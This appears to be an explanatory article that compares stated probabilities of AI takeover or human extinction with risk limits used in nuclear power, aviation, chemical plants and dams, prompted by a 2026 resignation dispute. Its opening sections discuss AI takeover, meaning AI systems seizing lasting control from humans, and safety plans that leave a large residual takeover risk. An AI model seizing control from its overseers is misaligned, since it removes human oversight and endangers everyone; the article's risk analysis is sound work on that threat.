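# Comparing AI takeover estimates with the risk limits of other hazardous fields

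## What a risk limit says and why AI estimates are compared with one

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, dams and chemical works set risk limits, which are stated levels of risk above which an activity does not go ahead without special justification. The limit for a member of the public is often one in ten thousand a year or less. Several of the people who build advanced AI systems have put the chance that AI kills everyone, or takes lasting control away from humans, at 10% or more. In September 2026, a very large number of people compared such estimates with risk limits.

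On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both on X of "gambling with our lives". He wrote in the post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length, that no other human activity poses this level of danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. He thought the risk from present models was low.

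Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Coxon's post had over 110 million views. It put the objection in everyday terms, writing that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The Boeing comparison fits Hubinger's words better than the first one because he was worried about systems that nobody has built yet.

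Some outlets altered the estimate when they repeated it. A fact box in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic, though Hubinger had written "I personally think" and, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the company declined to comment. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restates it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which is the same probability over less than half the time. Such errors are easy to make because a percentage alone omits most of what a safety engineer would want to know.

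### The parts of a limit

Besides the number, anyone using a risk limit has to know the harmful event it covers, the unit of exposure, who bears the risk, and what happens when an activity exceeds the limit.

How strict a risk limit is depends heavily on the event it covers, as two American nuclear proposals from the 1970s show. In 1973 staff of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. By "serious" they meant a radiation dose above the ceiling in the siting rules, for instance 25 rem to the whole body. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed a considerably looser limit, with the same frequency but for an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. Both proposals appear in NRC's *Development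 of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history.

Both proposals use the reactor-year as their unit, meaning one reactor running for one year. A country with 100 reactors accumulates 100 reactor-years each year, so a risk of one in a million per reactor-year becomes about one in ten thousand per year for the country. Aviation engineers count flight-hours, so total risk also grows with the amount of activity. Other figures apply to a single act, like the three-in-a-million chance attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton before the first nuclear test. Hubinger's figure covers the whole world over a decade.

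People disagree about whether such a gamble would happen once or repeatedly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, argues that a civilisation willing to accept one extinction risk after another is almost certain to go extinct eventually. The arithmetic is right, because a 1% risk taken a hundred times adds up to a 63% risk. A commenter replied that success with AI might end the series of gambles.

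The permitted risk depends on who bears it. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out the general framework used by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It sets the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. The limit for the general public is 1 in 10,000, because they did not choose the danger and are exposed to it for society's benefit. HSE says these limits "rarely bite", since actual risks are usually lower. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000. Comparing AI estimates with actual industry risks would therefore show a wider gap than comparing them with HSE's limits.

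HSE sorts risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and the activity must stop unless its operator can reduce the risk or there are "exceptional reasons" to continue. HSE calls risks in the middle region tolerable rather than acceptable, meaning that society is willing to live with them for the sake of some benefit, though not every individual would agree to them. For risks below about one in a million a year, HSE usually asks for nothing further unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. At sites that handle dangerous chemicals, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires operators to act to reduce a risk in the top region almost irrespective of cost. HSE nevertheless calls its numbers guidelines to be used with common sense. In June 2025 it said that it was reviewing its guidance for inspectors and did not intend to change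 the framework's principles.

HSE is stricter about new developments than existing ones. When a developer wants to build ordinary housing near a chemical plant, HSE advises against permission if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. It is stricter here because refusing a new estate costs little compared with refitting an old plant. On this reasoning, superintelligence seems more like the unbuilt estate than the old plant, unless giving it up would mean a very large loss, which people disagree about.

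### Individual risk, societal risk and three other terms

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* includes a worked example about an imaginary chemical plant that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The plant will run for 25 years. Each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure several hundred.

Individual risk is the chance per year that a particular exposed person dies from the hazard. For a neighbour who never leaves home and would certainly die in the explosion, it is 1 in 100,000. A neighbour who is away half the time has half that risk.

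Societal risk is the chance per year of an accident that kills a given number of people or more. For this plant, the chance of 20 or more deaths is 1 in 100,000. If a new housing estate brings 200 people within lethal range, each resident's individual risk is still 1 in 100,000, but the plant now has the same chance of killing 200 people in one accident. HSE sets a separate limit for societal risk. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

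Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The original plant has 20 × 1/100,000, or 0.0002, expected deaths a year, and 0.005 over its lifetime. A machine that kills one worker every 5,000 years on average has the same expected deaths per year. The measure makes it easy to add risks together, but it does not show whether the deaths happen one at a time or all at once.

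A safety goal is a level that designers or regulators aim for, but an operating facility can miss it without having to close. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths per ten billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output of one large nuclear plant, and a goal of fewer than 2. A plant with an estimated 5 deaths for that output would have met the limit but missed the goal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later adopted safety goals in a policy statement that it said "was not a regulation". A critic who presents a goal as a limit makes the other field look stricter than it is.

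ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. HSE values preventing one death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so the imaginary plant's 0.005 expected deaths come to £6,684, and the injuries raise the total to about £9,300. HSE then multiplies this total by a factor that favours safety, here at most about 10. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the danger, but could reasonably decline to spend £1 million. However, HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk.

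### Takeover, extinction and plans that leave a large risk

Hubinger's figure is for extinction, meaning the death of all humans. Many other estimates are for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the same week, distinguished the two in a post that Axios quotes. He expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently without better alignment, and says that most people, not all, "could die" if that happens. If someone gives takeover a 20% chance and thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone, their estimate for extinction through takeover is 10%. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if people used AI to design a biological weapon.

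Public debate tends to lump different outcomes together as "doom". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is too vague to use in a risk limit. Limits in other fields are set on deaths, or on physical conditions that can lead to deaths, such as melted reactor fuel. A takeover that left everyone alive would add nothing to the expected deaths, though most people would still consider it harmful.

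Critics direct the comparison at safety researchers as well as companies. Some researchers publish minimal safety plans, which describe the least a developer with little time or goodwill should do, and they may concede that a large risk would remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a plan cuts the chance of takeover from 30% to 15%. A critic will object that no regulator would license a reactor because its operator had halved a 30% chance of meltdown, and that publishing the plan makes the remaining 15% look acceptable. The researcher can answer that they are claiming only that the plan reduces the risk. Someone who cannot stop a project but halves its danger has done a great deal of good, and does not have to call the remaining risk tolerable.

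Both positions seem right but incomplete. However, the researcher loses the defence "We did what was practicable", because in HSE's scheme it excuses a remaining risk only when that risk is already below the limit. Coxon's complaint about the companies is similar. He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure under which it takes place, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also wanted "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists before anyone attempts alignment at speed, which is close to HSE's demand for exceptional reasons.

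### The size of the gap and the verdict on it

Much of the September argument confused the question of how large the gap is between an AI estimate and a risk limit with the question of whether that gap shows that the AI risk is unacceptable.

The gap between an AI estimate and a risk limit depends a surprising amount on the terms of the comparison. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1 in 100 a year for every person alive, a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. But HSE also puts the ordinary background risk of death at around 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Considered only as individual risk, the risk Hubinger estimates would roughly double an average person's chance of dying in a given year, which is bad but hardly conveys the end of the species. HSE's societal limit reflects the scale of extinction even less. Read literally, it covers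 any accident with 50 or more deaths, including extinction, and Hubinger's estimate is only fifty times higher, because the limit treats the loss of eight billion people like the loss of fifty.

Even a very large gap between an AI estimate and a risk limit would not settle whether the risk is too high, because either number may be unsound. Shendruk objects that no data support the estimate. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, contrast AI forecasters with analysts of airline crashes and write that many of the forecasters held their beliefs before it was clear what the technology could do. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* adds that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems acceptable.

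The limits also have weaknesses. HSE based its societal limit on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If a figure from a chemical site may not apply to a dam, applying it to extinction needs an argument. Public feeling about planes can't settle the matter either. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, so airlines seem dangerous compared with cars when they are not.

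Some of these doubts count against the AI companies. HSE also holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", and extinction is the obvious candidate. HSE has also acted on risks below the level at which it usually requires no further action. In the late 1990s, the yearly chance of dying from domestic and other gas use in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below that level, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks because the public minded how those deaths happened.

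To compare an AI estimate with a risk limit, a careful analyst first identifies the event the limit covers, its unit, who bears the risk and the consequences. The analyst then establishes whether the AI estimate concerns takeover or extinction, and over what period, before converting both figures into the same units and checking whether the two probabilities rest on similar kinds of evidence. The last steps are to judge the risk in light of the benefits, the alternatives and the consent of those exposed, and then to decide what anyone should do.

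## Reading the limits in aviation and nuclear power

People who compare AI estimates with the risks that other industries accept usually cite planes and nuclear reactors. The well-known figures are one in a billion per flight-hour for airliners and one in ten thousand per reactor-year for severe damage to a reactor's core. Both are easy to misread. The aviation figure covers one kind of failure in an aircraft's systems, not crashes from all causes. The nuclear figure is a goal, and reactor cores have melted more often than it allows.

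### The one-in-a-billion rule

US regulations require any "catastrophic failure condition" in the systems of a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", a phrase they define only in words. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets it as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show compliance. The circular is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method.

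A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The same probability limit applies whether two people would die or four hundred, so larger aircraft do not face a stricter one. Less severe conditions have looser limits. A hazardous condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, may have a probability of up to about one in ten million per flight-hour. The limit for a major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins but kills nobody, is about one in 100,000 per flight-hour.

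The FAA also describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody should expect to occur even once in the working life of all aircraft of a given type. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, the fleet will log 60 million flight-hours. A condition with a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour would then have about a 6% chance of occurring at least once in the fleet.

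An aircraft design must do more than meet the numerical limit. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and with narrow exceptions it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. It also rejects a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can occur.

### How the figure was derived

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to FAA's account, the British Civil Aviation Authority reasoned in three steps:

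1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours.
2. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, so accidents of that kind should happen less than once in ten million flight-hours.
3. An aircraft was assumed to have no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each could have a hundredth of that allowance.

Multiplied together, 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 gives one in a billion.

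The authority took the last step for convenience. For Concorde, it had limited only the total for all catastrophic conditions, at one in ten million. It found adding up every hazard on an aircraft onerous and somewhat impractical, so it assumed there were a hundred conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

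The limit was based on the accident rate of the time, so it initially described how safe flying already was. Nobody had asked the public what chance of a crash it would accept. The derivation also gives a rate for severe accidents from any cause, one in a million per flight-hour, which is a thousand times the better-known figure of one in a billion. A critic of AI companies would need the any-cause rate to make a comparison with a whole disaster. The FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

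The rule also leaves out many causes of crashes. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilot error. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage, and separate rules cover engine rotor bursts and most of the aircraft's structure. A limit on failures in an aircraft's own systems also has little to do with accidents like the one in January 2025, when a regional jet approaching Washington collided with a US Army helicopter and 67 people died.

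### How often airliners crash

Over the five years to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Ten years earlier the rate was one in 3.5 million.

Comparing this with a limit per flight-hour requires the average length of a flight. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures for the world's jets in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight. At that length, IATA's rate is about one fatal accident in 13 million flight-hours, roughly 75 times one in a billion. The figure is approximate because IATA also counts turboprops, which tend to fly shorter routes.

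Boeing lists 31 fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025. Jets had logged 1.26 billion flight-hours by the end of 2014, as Flight Safety Foundation reported from an earlier edition of Boeing's count, and 1.969 billion by the end of 2025. If jets flew about as many hours in 2015 as in 2014, they flew about 650 million hours from 2016 to 2025. That is one fatal accident per 21 million hours, about 50 times a rate of one per billion hours. Boeing left out Air India 171, which crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board, because an international study group had not yet settled what kind of accident it was. Including it would barely change the rate.

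So the chance that a flight-hour ends in a fatal accident is about 50 to 75 times the figure people often quote, but still below the one in ten million that the British authority allowed for system faults alone. If every jet flying in 2025 had had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, those failures would have caused about eight disasters worldwide that year. Boeing's list averages three fatal accidents a year from all causes. Designers and airlines do considerably better than the rule requires, and the same pattern appears in British workplaces.

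Figures for a single year are less reliable, partly because organisations count differently. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024. IATA counted eight, up from seven. ICAO covers only scheduled services, while IATA also includes other commercial flights, such as repositioning flights and humanitarian charters. In ICAO's figures, the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

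Individual risk is the relevant measure for a passenger. IATA calculates it by weighting each accident by the share of people on board who died, and it averaged 0.12 per million flights over the five years. Someone who takes ten flights a year therefore has a yearly risk of about 1.2 in a million. Both organisations also aim for zero deaths, but they treat this as a safety goal rather than a limit.

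### How manufacturers show that an aircraft complies

Engineers begin by listing what the aircraft's systems do and working out what would happen if each function failed. They classify the resulting conditions by severity. For a catastrophic condition in a complex system, they usually build a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and traces it back to every combination of smaller failures that could produce it. If the failures in a combination are independent, they multiply their probabilities, and then they add up the probabilities of the combinations.

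A worked example in the FAA's circular shows why the agency does not rely on the total. One of the example's seven combinations of failures pairs a failure during flight with a hidden failure that is already present. The first has a rate of one in ten million per hour, so its chance during a 2.5-hour flight is 0.25 in a million. The hidden failure has a rate of four in a million per hour, but mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present can reach 4 in 1,000. The product is one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per flight-hour. All seven combinations add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight-hour, just inside the limit.

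The design still fails because the chance that its hidden failure is present is four times the 1 in 1,000 that FAA allows. Another combination fails a different test. Once its hidden failure has occurred, a single further fault would cause the disaster, and that fault occurs at twice FAA's limit of 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour. FAA introduced these tests in its final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), where it attributes past accidents and incidents partly to weak standards for hidden failures. The older regulations did not prevent FAA from certifying an aircraft that was one fault away from catastrophe without anyone knowing.

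Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so FAA asks for separate studies of what could break that assumption. A burst tyre or a fire might cut two hydraulic lines that run through the same part of the aircraft. Two computers built to the same faulty specification might fail together. (For errors in software, FAA relies on a disciplined development process instead of a failure probability.)

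Service history supplies much of the evidence for a fault tree, and for a simple system that closely resembles one already flying on many aircraft, it may be enough together with engineering judgement. But it cannot directly confirm a rate of one in a billion per flight-hour. To do that with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight-hours in which the condition never happened. All the commercial jets in Boeing's statistics combined have logged fewer than two billion since 1959. The figure for an aircraft is therefore always a calculation. The FAA concedes that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, which is why it writes "on the order of" and may accept a result up to three times the limit.

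### The American safety goals

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, because severe accidents are too rare to count at any one plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement in 1986 that sets goals relative to the risks people living near a plant already face. As a later NRC staff paper restates, an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their total risk of prompt death from other accidents. An NRC fact sheet gives the equivalent goal for cancer as 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

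Prompt deaths occur within days or weeks of a very high dose of radiation. The goal for these deaths applies to people living within a mile of the site boundary, according to Kadak's MIT lecture *Safety Goals* (2008). The cancer goal extends to ten miles.

Engineers usually convert the percentages into yearly risks to an individual. They take an American's chance of dying in an accident as about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in ten million. They take the chance of dying of cancer as about 2 in 1,000 a year, which gives 2 in a million. These goals are the most direct nuclear counterparts to a statement of one person's chance of dying, although they apply to a single plant.

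NRC also has a goal for society as a whole. The risk from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. This goal sets no numerical limit for accidents that kill a thousand people, or a hundred thousand. The numerical goals do not set one either, because they are averages over the people living nearby and, like any measure of individual risk, stay the same when more people move in.

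### Core damage and large releases

Engineers also use core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged. This is easier to calculate than a neighbour's risk of death, which requires further assumptions about wind, evacuation and the effects of radiation. The usual American benchmark is one in ten thousand per reactor-year.

The core damage frequency benchmark has a less certain status than its fame suggests. NRC (1998) treated it as a subsidiary objective, below the health goals. NRC (2000) records that the agency's expert advisers wanted to make it a fundamental goal, with a value of one in ten thousand. In those years the agency's strategic plan also had a performance measure of "zero reactor accidents". A critic could therefore have quoted either figure as the American standard for reactor accidents, but neither was a limit on an operating plant.

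Damage to the core may not harm anyone outside the plant, because a containment building may hold the radioactive material. The 1986 policy statement therefore also proposed a guideline for NRC staff to examine, that a large release into the environment should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff came to use once in 100,000 reactor-years for a large early release, meaning one that occurs before people nearby have had time to leave.

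These figures stand in for the health goals. A plant that has a large early release once in 100,000 years meets the prompt-death goal of 5 in 10 million if such a release gives the average neighbour no more than a 5% chance of prompt death. A plant whose core is damaged once in 10,000 years meets the cancer goal if the damage gives the average neighbour no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. These conditions seem easy to meet for a reactor with a sound containment, so a plant can miss the core damage figure and still satisfy the health goals by a wide margin.

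Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes a proposal by NRC staff for new advanced reactor rules, known as Part 53, that would require applicants to use a single comprehensive measure of a plant's risk. The alliance, a think tank that favours advanced reactors, calls this a departure from how the NRC had previously used risk figures.

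### How Britain and other countries differ

Britain uses a different kind of limit, based on the annual risk of death to a member of the public. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first developed its framework for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries, so the same figures apply to both. A risk above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

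Britain's upper figure is the level at which an activity normally has to stop, whereas the American cancer goal is a level to aim for. The British figure is 50 times higher, but this doesn't show that Britain is far laxer than the United States. Britain's lower figure of one in a million is a closer equivalent, and it falls between the American goals for prompt death and cancer. Both countries also use a figure of one in 10,000, but for different risks. In Britain it is the chance that a particular person dies, and in the United States it is the chance that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged, which may kill nobody.

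Other countries differ more in what they measure. The entries below for South Korea, Japan, Finland and Sweden describe their goals as of 2018.

| Country | Goals or limits for people and the environment | Supporting figures for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Added risk of prompt death and of fatal cancer at most 0.1% of background | Core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year; large early release, 1 in 100,000 |
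| United Kingdom | Individual risk unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | ALARP between the two levels |
| South Korea | Added risk at most 0.1% of background; frequency of large releases | Core damage; large early release |
| Japan | Risk of prompt death and of fatal cancer, 1 in a million a year; frequency of large releases | Core damage; failure of the containment |
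| Finland | Yearly radiation dose; release of radioactive caesium | Core damage; large release |
| Sweden | Long-term contamination of land; early deaths | Large release, 1 in 10 million a year |

Finland and Sweden consider damage that a death count would miss. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, more than 100,000 people left their homes, though nobody died promptly from radiation. Such an accident can meet a goal for limiting prompt deaths and still be a national disaster, much as an AI takeover without deaths would be a disaster for everyone.

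### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that traces accidents from an initial fault to their consequences. The analyst lists the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of electricity from the grid. For each event, the analyst considers in turn whether each piece of safety equipment that should respond works or fails, and estimates the chance of failure with fault trees like those used in aviation. This produces many accident sequences, each with its own frequency. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of the sequences in which the fuel overheats. In further stages, the analyst estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

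A simplified example with invented numbers shows one sequence. A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down, so plants have emergency diesel generators in case the grid fails. Suppose a plant loses its grid connection once in 20 years, each of its two generators fails to start one time in 50, and one time in five workers fail to restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of this sequence is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/5, or 4 in a million per year. This is well within the goal of one in 10,000, but the plant's total would also include many other sequences.

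But the calculation is valid only if the generators fail independently. Suppose a flood that cuts the grid connection and disables both generators happens once in 1,000 years, and that workers then fail to restore power half the time. The frequency of this sequence is 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 125 times that of the first sequence and five times the whole goal. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

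The most serious weakness of probabilistic risk assessment is that its total leaves out any accident sequence nobody has thought of. Analysts can measure how often pumps and generators fail, because plants test them regularly and keep records, but they have far less evidence about rare floods or operators' decisions in a crisis. An assessment is still useful when its total is unreliable, because it shows which sequences matter most. If it identified the flood sequence above, for example, the plant's managers would know to move the generators uphill.

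### Melted cores against the goal

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, enough for a rough check on the total. Five large reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the rate in the American goal.

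The count depends on what one includes. Fuel also melted in some smaller or older power reactors, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three makes eight, or about one in 2,500. But a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and counting them as one accident reduces the original five to three, or about one in 6,700.

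These differences matter because the numbers are so small. If every reactor had run at a core damage frequency of exactly one in 10,000, two cores would have melted on average by now. If each core had melted independently, the chance of five or more would have been only about 5%, and that many would be fairly strong evidence that reactors have missed the goal. However, the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about one in three. The record is therefore worse than the goal, but it does not prove that the underlying risk is higher than the goal. It is much stronger evidence that reactors are not far safer than the goal, because the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 900 if the average reactor had had a core damage frequency of one in 100,000.

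This record is also not quite a fair test of an American goal, because four of the five cores were outside the United States and the reactor at Chernobyl had a design that no Western country used for its power stations. Operators have also changed their plants after each accident, so the past average may overstate the present risk. But these points apply less well to the claim that analysts know the risk of a meltdown in advance, since the flood at Fukushima hit plants in a rich country with an experienced industry.

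The gap is wider for large releases of radioactive material. Chernobyl and Fukushima both had one, which makes two in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 10,000. At Three Mile Island, the containment held nearly all the material. The 1986 proposal was one in a million, so large releases have been about a hundred times as frequent as that. The record looks much better when measured by prompt deaths, because the people who died of radiation sickness soon after Chernobyl were plant staff and firefighters, whom the American goal does not cover.

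The record shows what risk nuclear power has imposed, while the goals show what regulators consider good enough. For core damage, the two differ by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the differences between AI estimates. The choice between record and target matters more in aviation, where the famous limit and the actual rate of fatal accidents differ by a factor of at least 50.

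### American nuclear policy since May 2025

The American rules are also changing. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 (Federal Register, 2025), which requires NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order makes it part of the agency's mission to facilitate nuclear power while ensuring safety. In licensing, NRC must now consider the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security as well as the risks. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the order's deadlines as nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months, or late November 2026, for final ones.

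The change most relevant to risk limits concerns everyday exposure to radiation. The NRC has long required plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty similar to Britain's ALARP. In July 2026 it proposed dropping this requirement. NRC (2026) described the proposal as a modernisation that reaffirms current safety standards. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was raising the standard for clarity and "not lowering the standard for safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*.

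Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), disagrees. In UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), he argues that workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save the industry money. Both descriptions may be accurate, because NRC can leave a dose limit unchanged and still allow more exposure if it no longer requires operators to make reasonable efforts to stay below it. Under Britain's framework, that would be a substantial loss, since most of the framework's practical effect comes from the duty to reduce risks already under the limit.

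A separate proposal would change how NRC licenses reactors and let builders start some early work on a site under a general licence. According to NRC, Nieh said that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The safety goals are in a policy statement, outside these regulations, and NRC's fact sheet still gave the 1986 cancer goal in May 2026, a year after the order. NRC can therefore loosen the process that enforces safety without changing the numbers that critics quote.

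None of this is final. According to a timetable from Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), public comment on the radiation proposal closed on 31 August, and the final rule is expected in February 2027, almost three months after the order's deadline.

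## Reading dam safety limits, which tighten as more people could die

Dams offer the closest engineering model for a risk like AI takeover, because the limit for a dam depends on how many people its failure would kill. A dam above a city usually has to be safer than one above a few farms, whereas the one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft and the numerical American nuclear goals don't change with the number of people who could die. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists dam limits alongside thresholds from other fields, such as bridges, rockets and reactors. It concludes that many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

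Dam owners adopted this approach fairly recently. In the late 1970s they mostly relied on broad hazard classes, so a dam that could kill a few people fell in the same class as one that could kill several thousand. *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter by the Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers, traces the newer guidelines to dissatisfaction with that system.

### The Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines

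The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage. It issued its first interim guidelines on their risks in 1997, and the current version is *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022).

Engineers estimate the chance per year that a dam fails and releases its reservoir, for which the guideline is 1 in 10,000. They also estimate expected deaths per year, for which the guideline is 0.001, or one death every thousand years on average.

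The bureau combines the two in a chart. The horizontal axis shows how many people a failure would kill, the vertical axis shows its yearly probability, and each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. The guideline is a line that is flat at 1 in 10,000 for failures that would kill up to 10 people, slopes down between 10 and 1,000 deaths, and is flat again at 1 in a million beyond that.

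The bureau gives a separate reason for each part. In 2019 about 0.9% of US residents died from all causes, so a 1 in 10,000 risk from a dam adds only about 1% to an average person's chance of dying that year. The line then slopes because the bureau holds dams that could kill many people to a higher standard. It flattens again because at some point further improvements cost too much for what they achieve. Without the flat part, the bureau might spend repair money on dams that are already very unlikely to fail instead of on far more dangerous ones.

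A dam above the line can continue to operate. The bureau says only that the case for reducing or further studying the risk grows as the estimate rises. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2014) uses the same two figures, but calls a risk at or above either one "unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances". The Corps therefore has a risk limit, while the bureau's guideline works more like a safety goal. The bureau also disclaims any view on how much risk society should accept, so a critic who cites 0.001 expected deaths as the level society tolerates is going beyond what the bureau claims.

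### Dams that would kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people

Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the tolerated failure probability is 0.001 divided by the number of people the failure would kill:

- For 10 deaths, 0.001/10 is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- For 100 deaths, 0.001/100 is 1 in 100,000 a year.
- For 1,000 deaths, 0.001/1,000 is 1 in a million a year.

For a dam whose failure would kill only two people, the same division would allow a failure every 2,000 years. The flat part of the line sets a stricter limit. The bureau has more reason to act if any dam's chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, however few people would die.

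Both American agencies count only the deaths that a dam's failure adds. If a flood would drown 20 people with the dam intact and 120 if the dam burst, engineers enter 100 deaths on the chart.

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), whose guidelines influenced the American ones, uses a similar line that flattens at a lower death toll. The table compares the limits for a dam whose failure would always kill the same number of people.

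| Deaths if the dam fails | Bureau of Reclamation | Army Corps of Engineers | ANCOLD 2003, existing dams | ANCOLD 2003, new dams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million, with an official review | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
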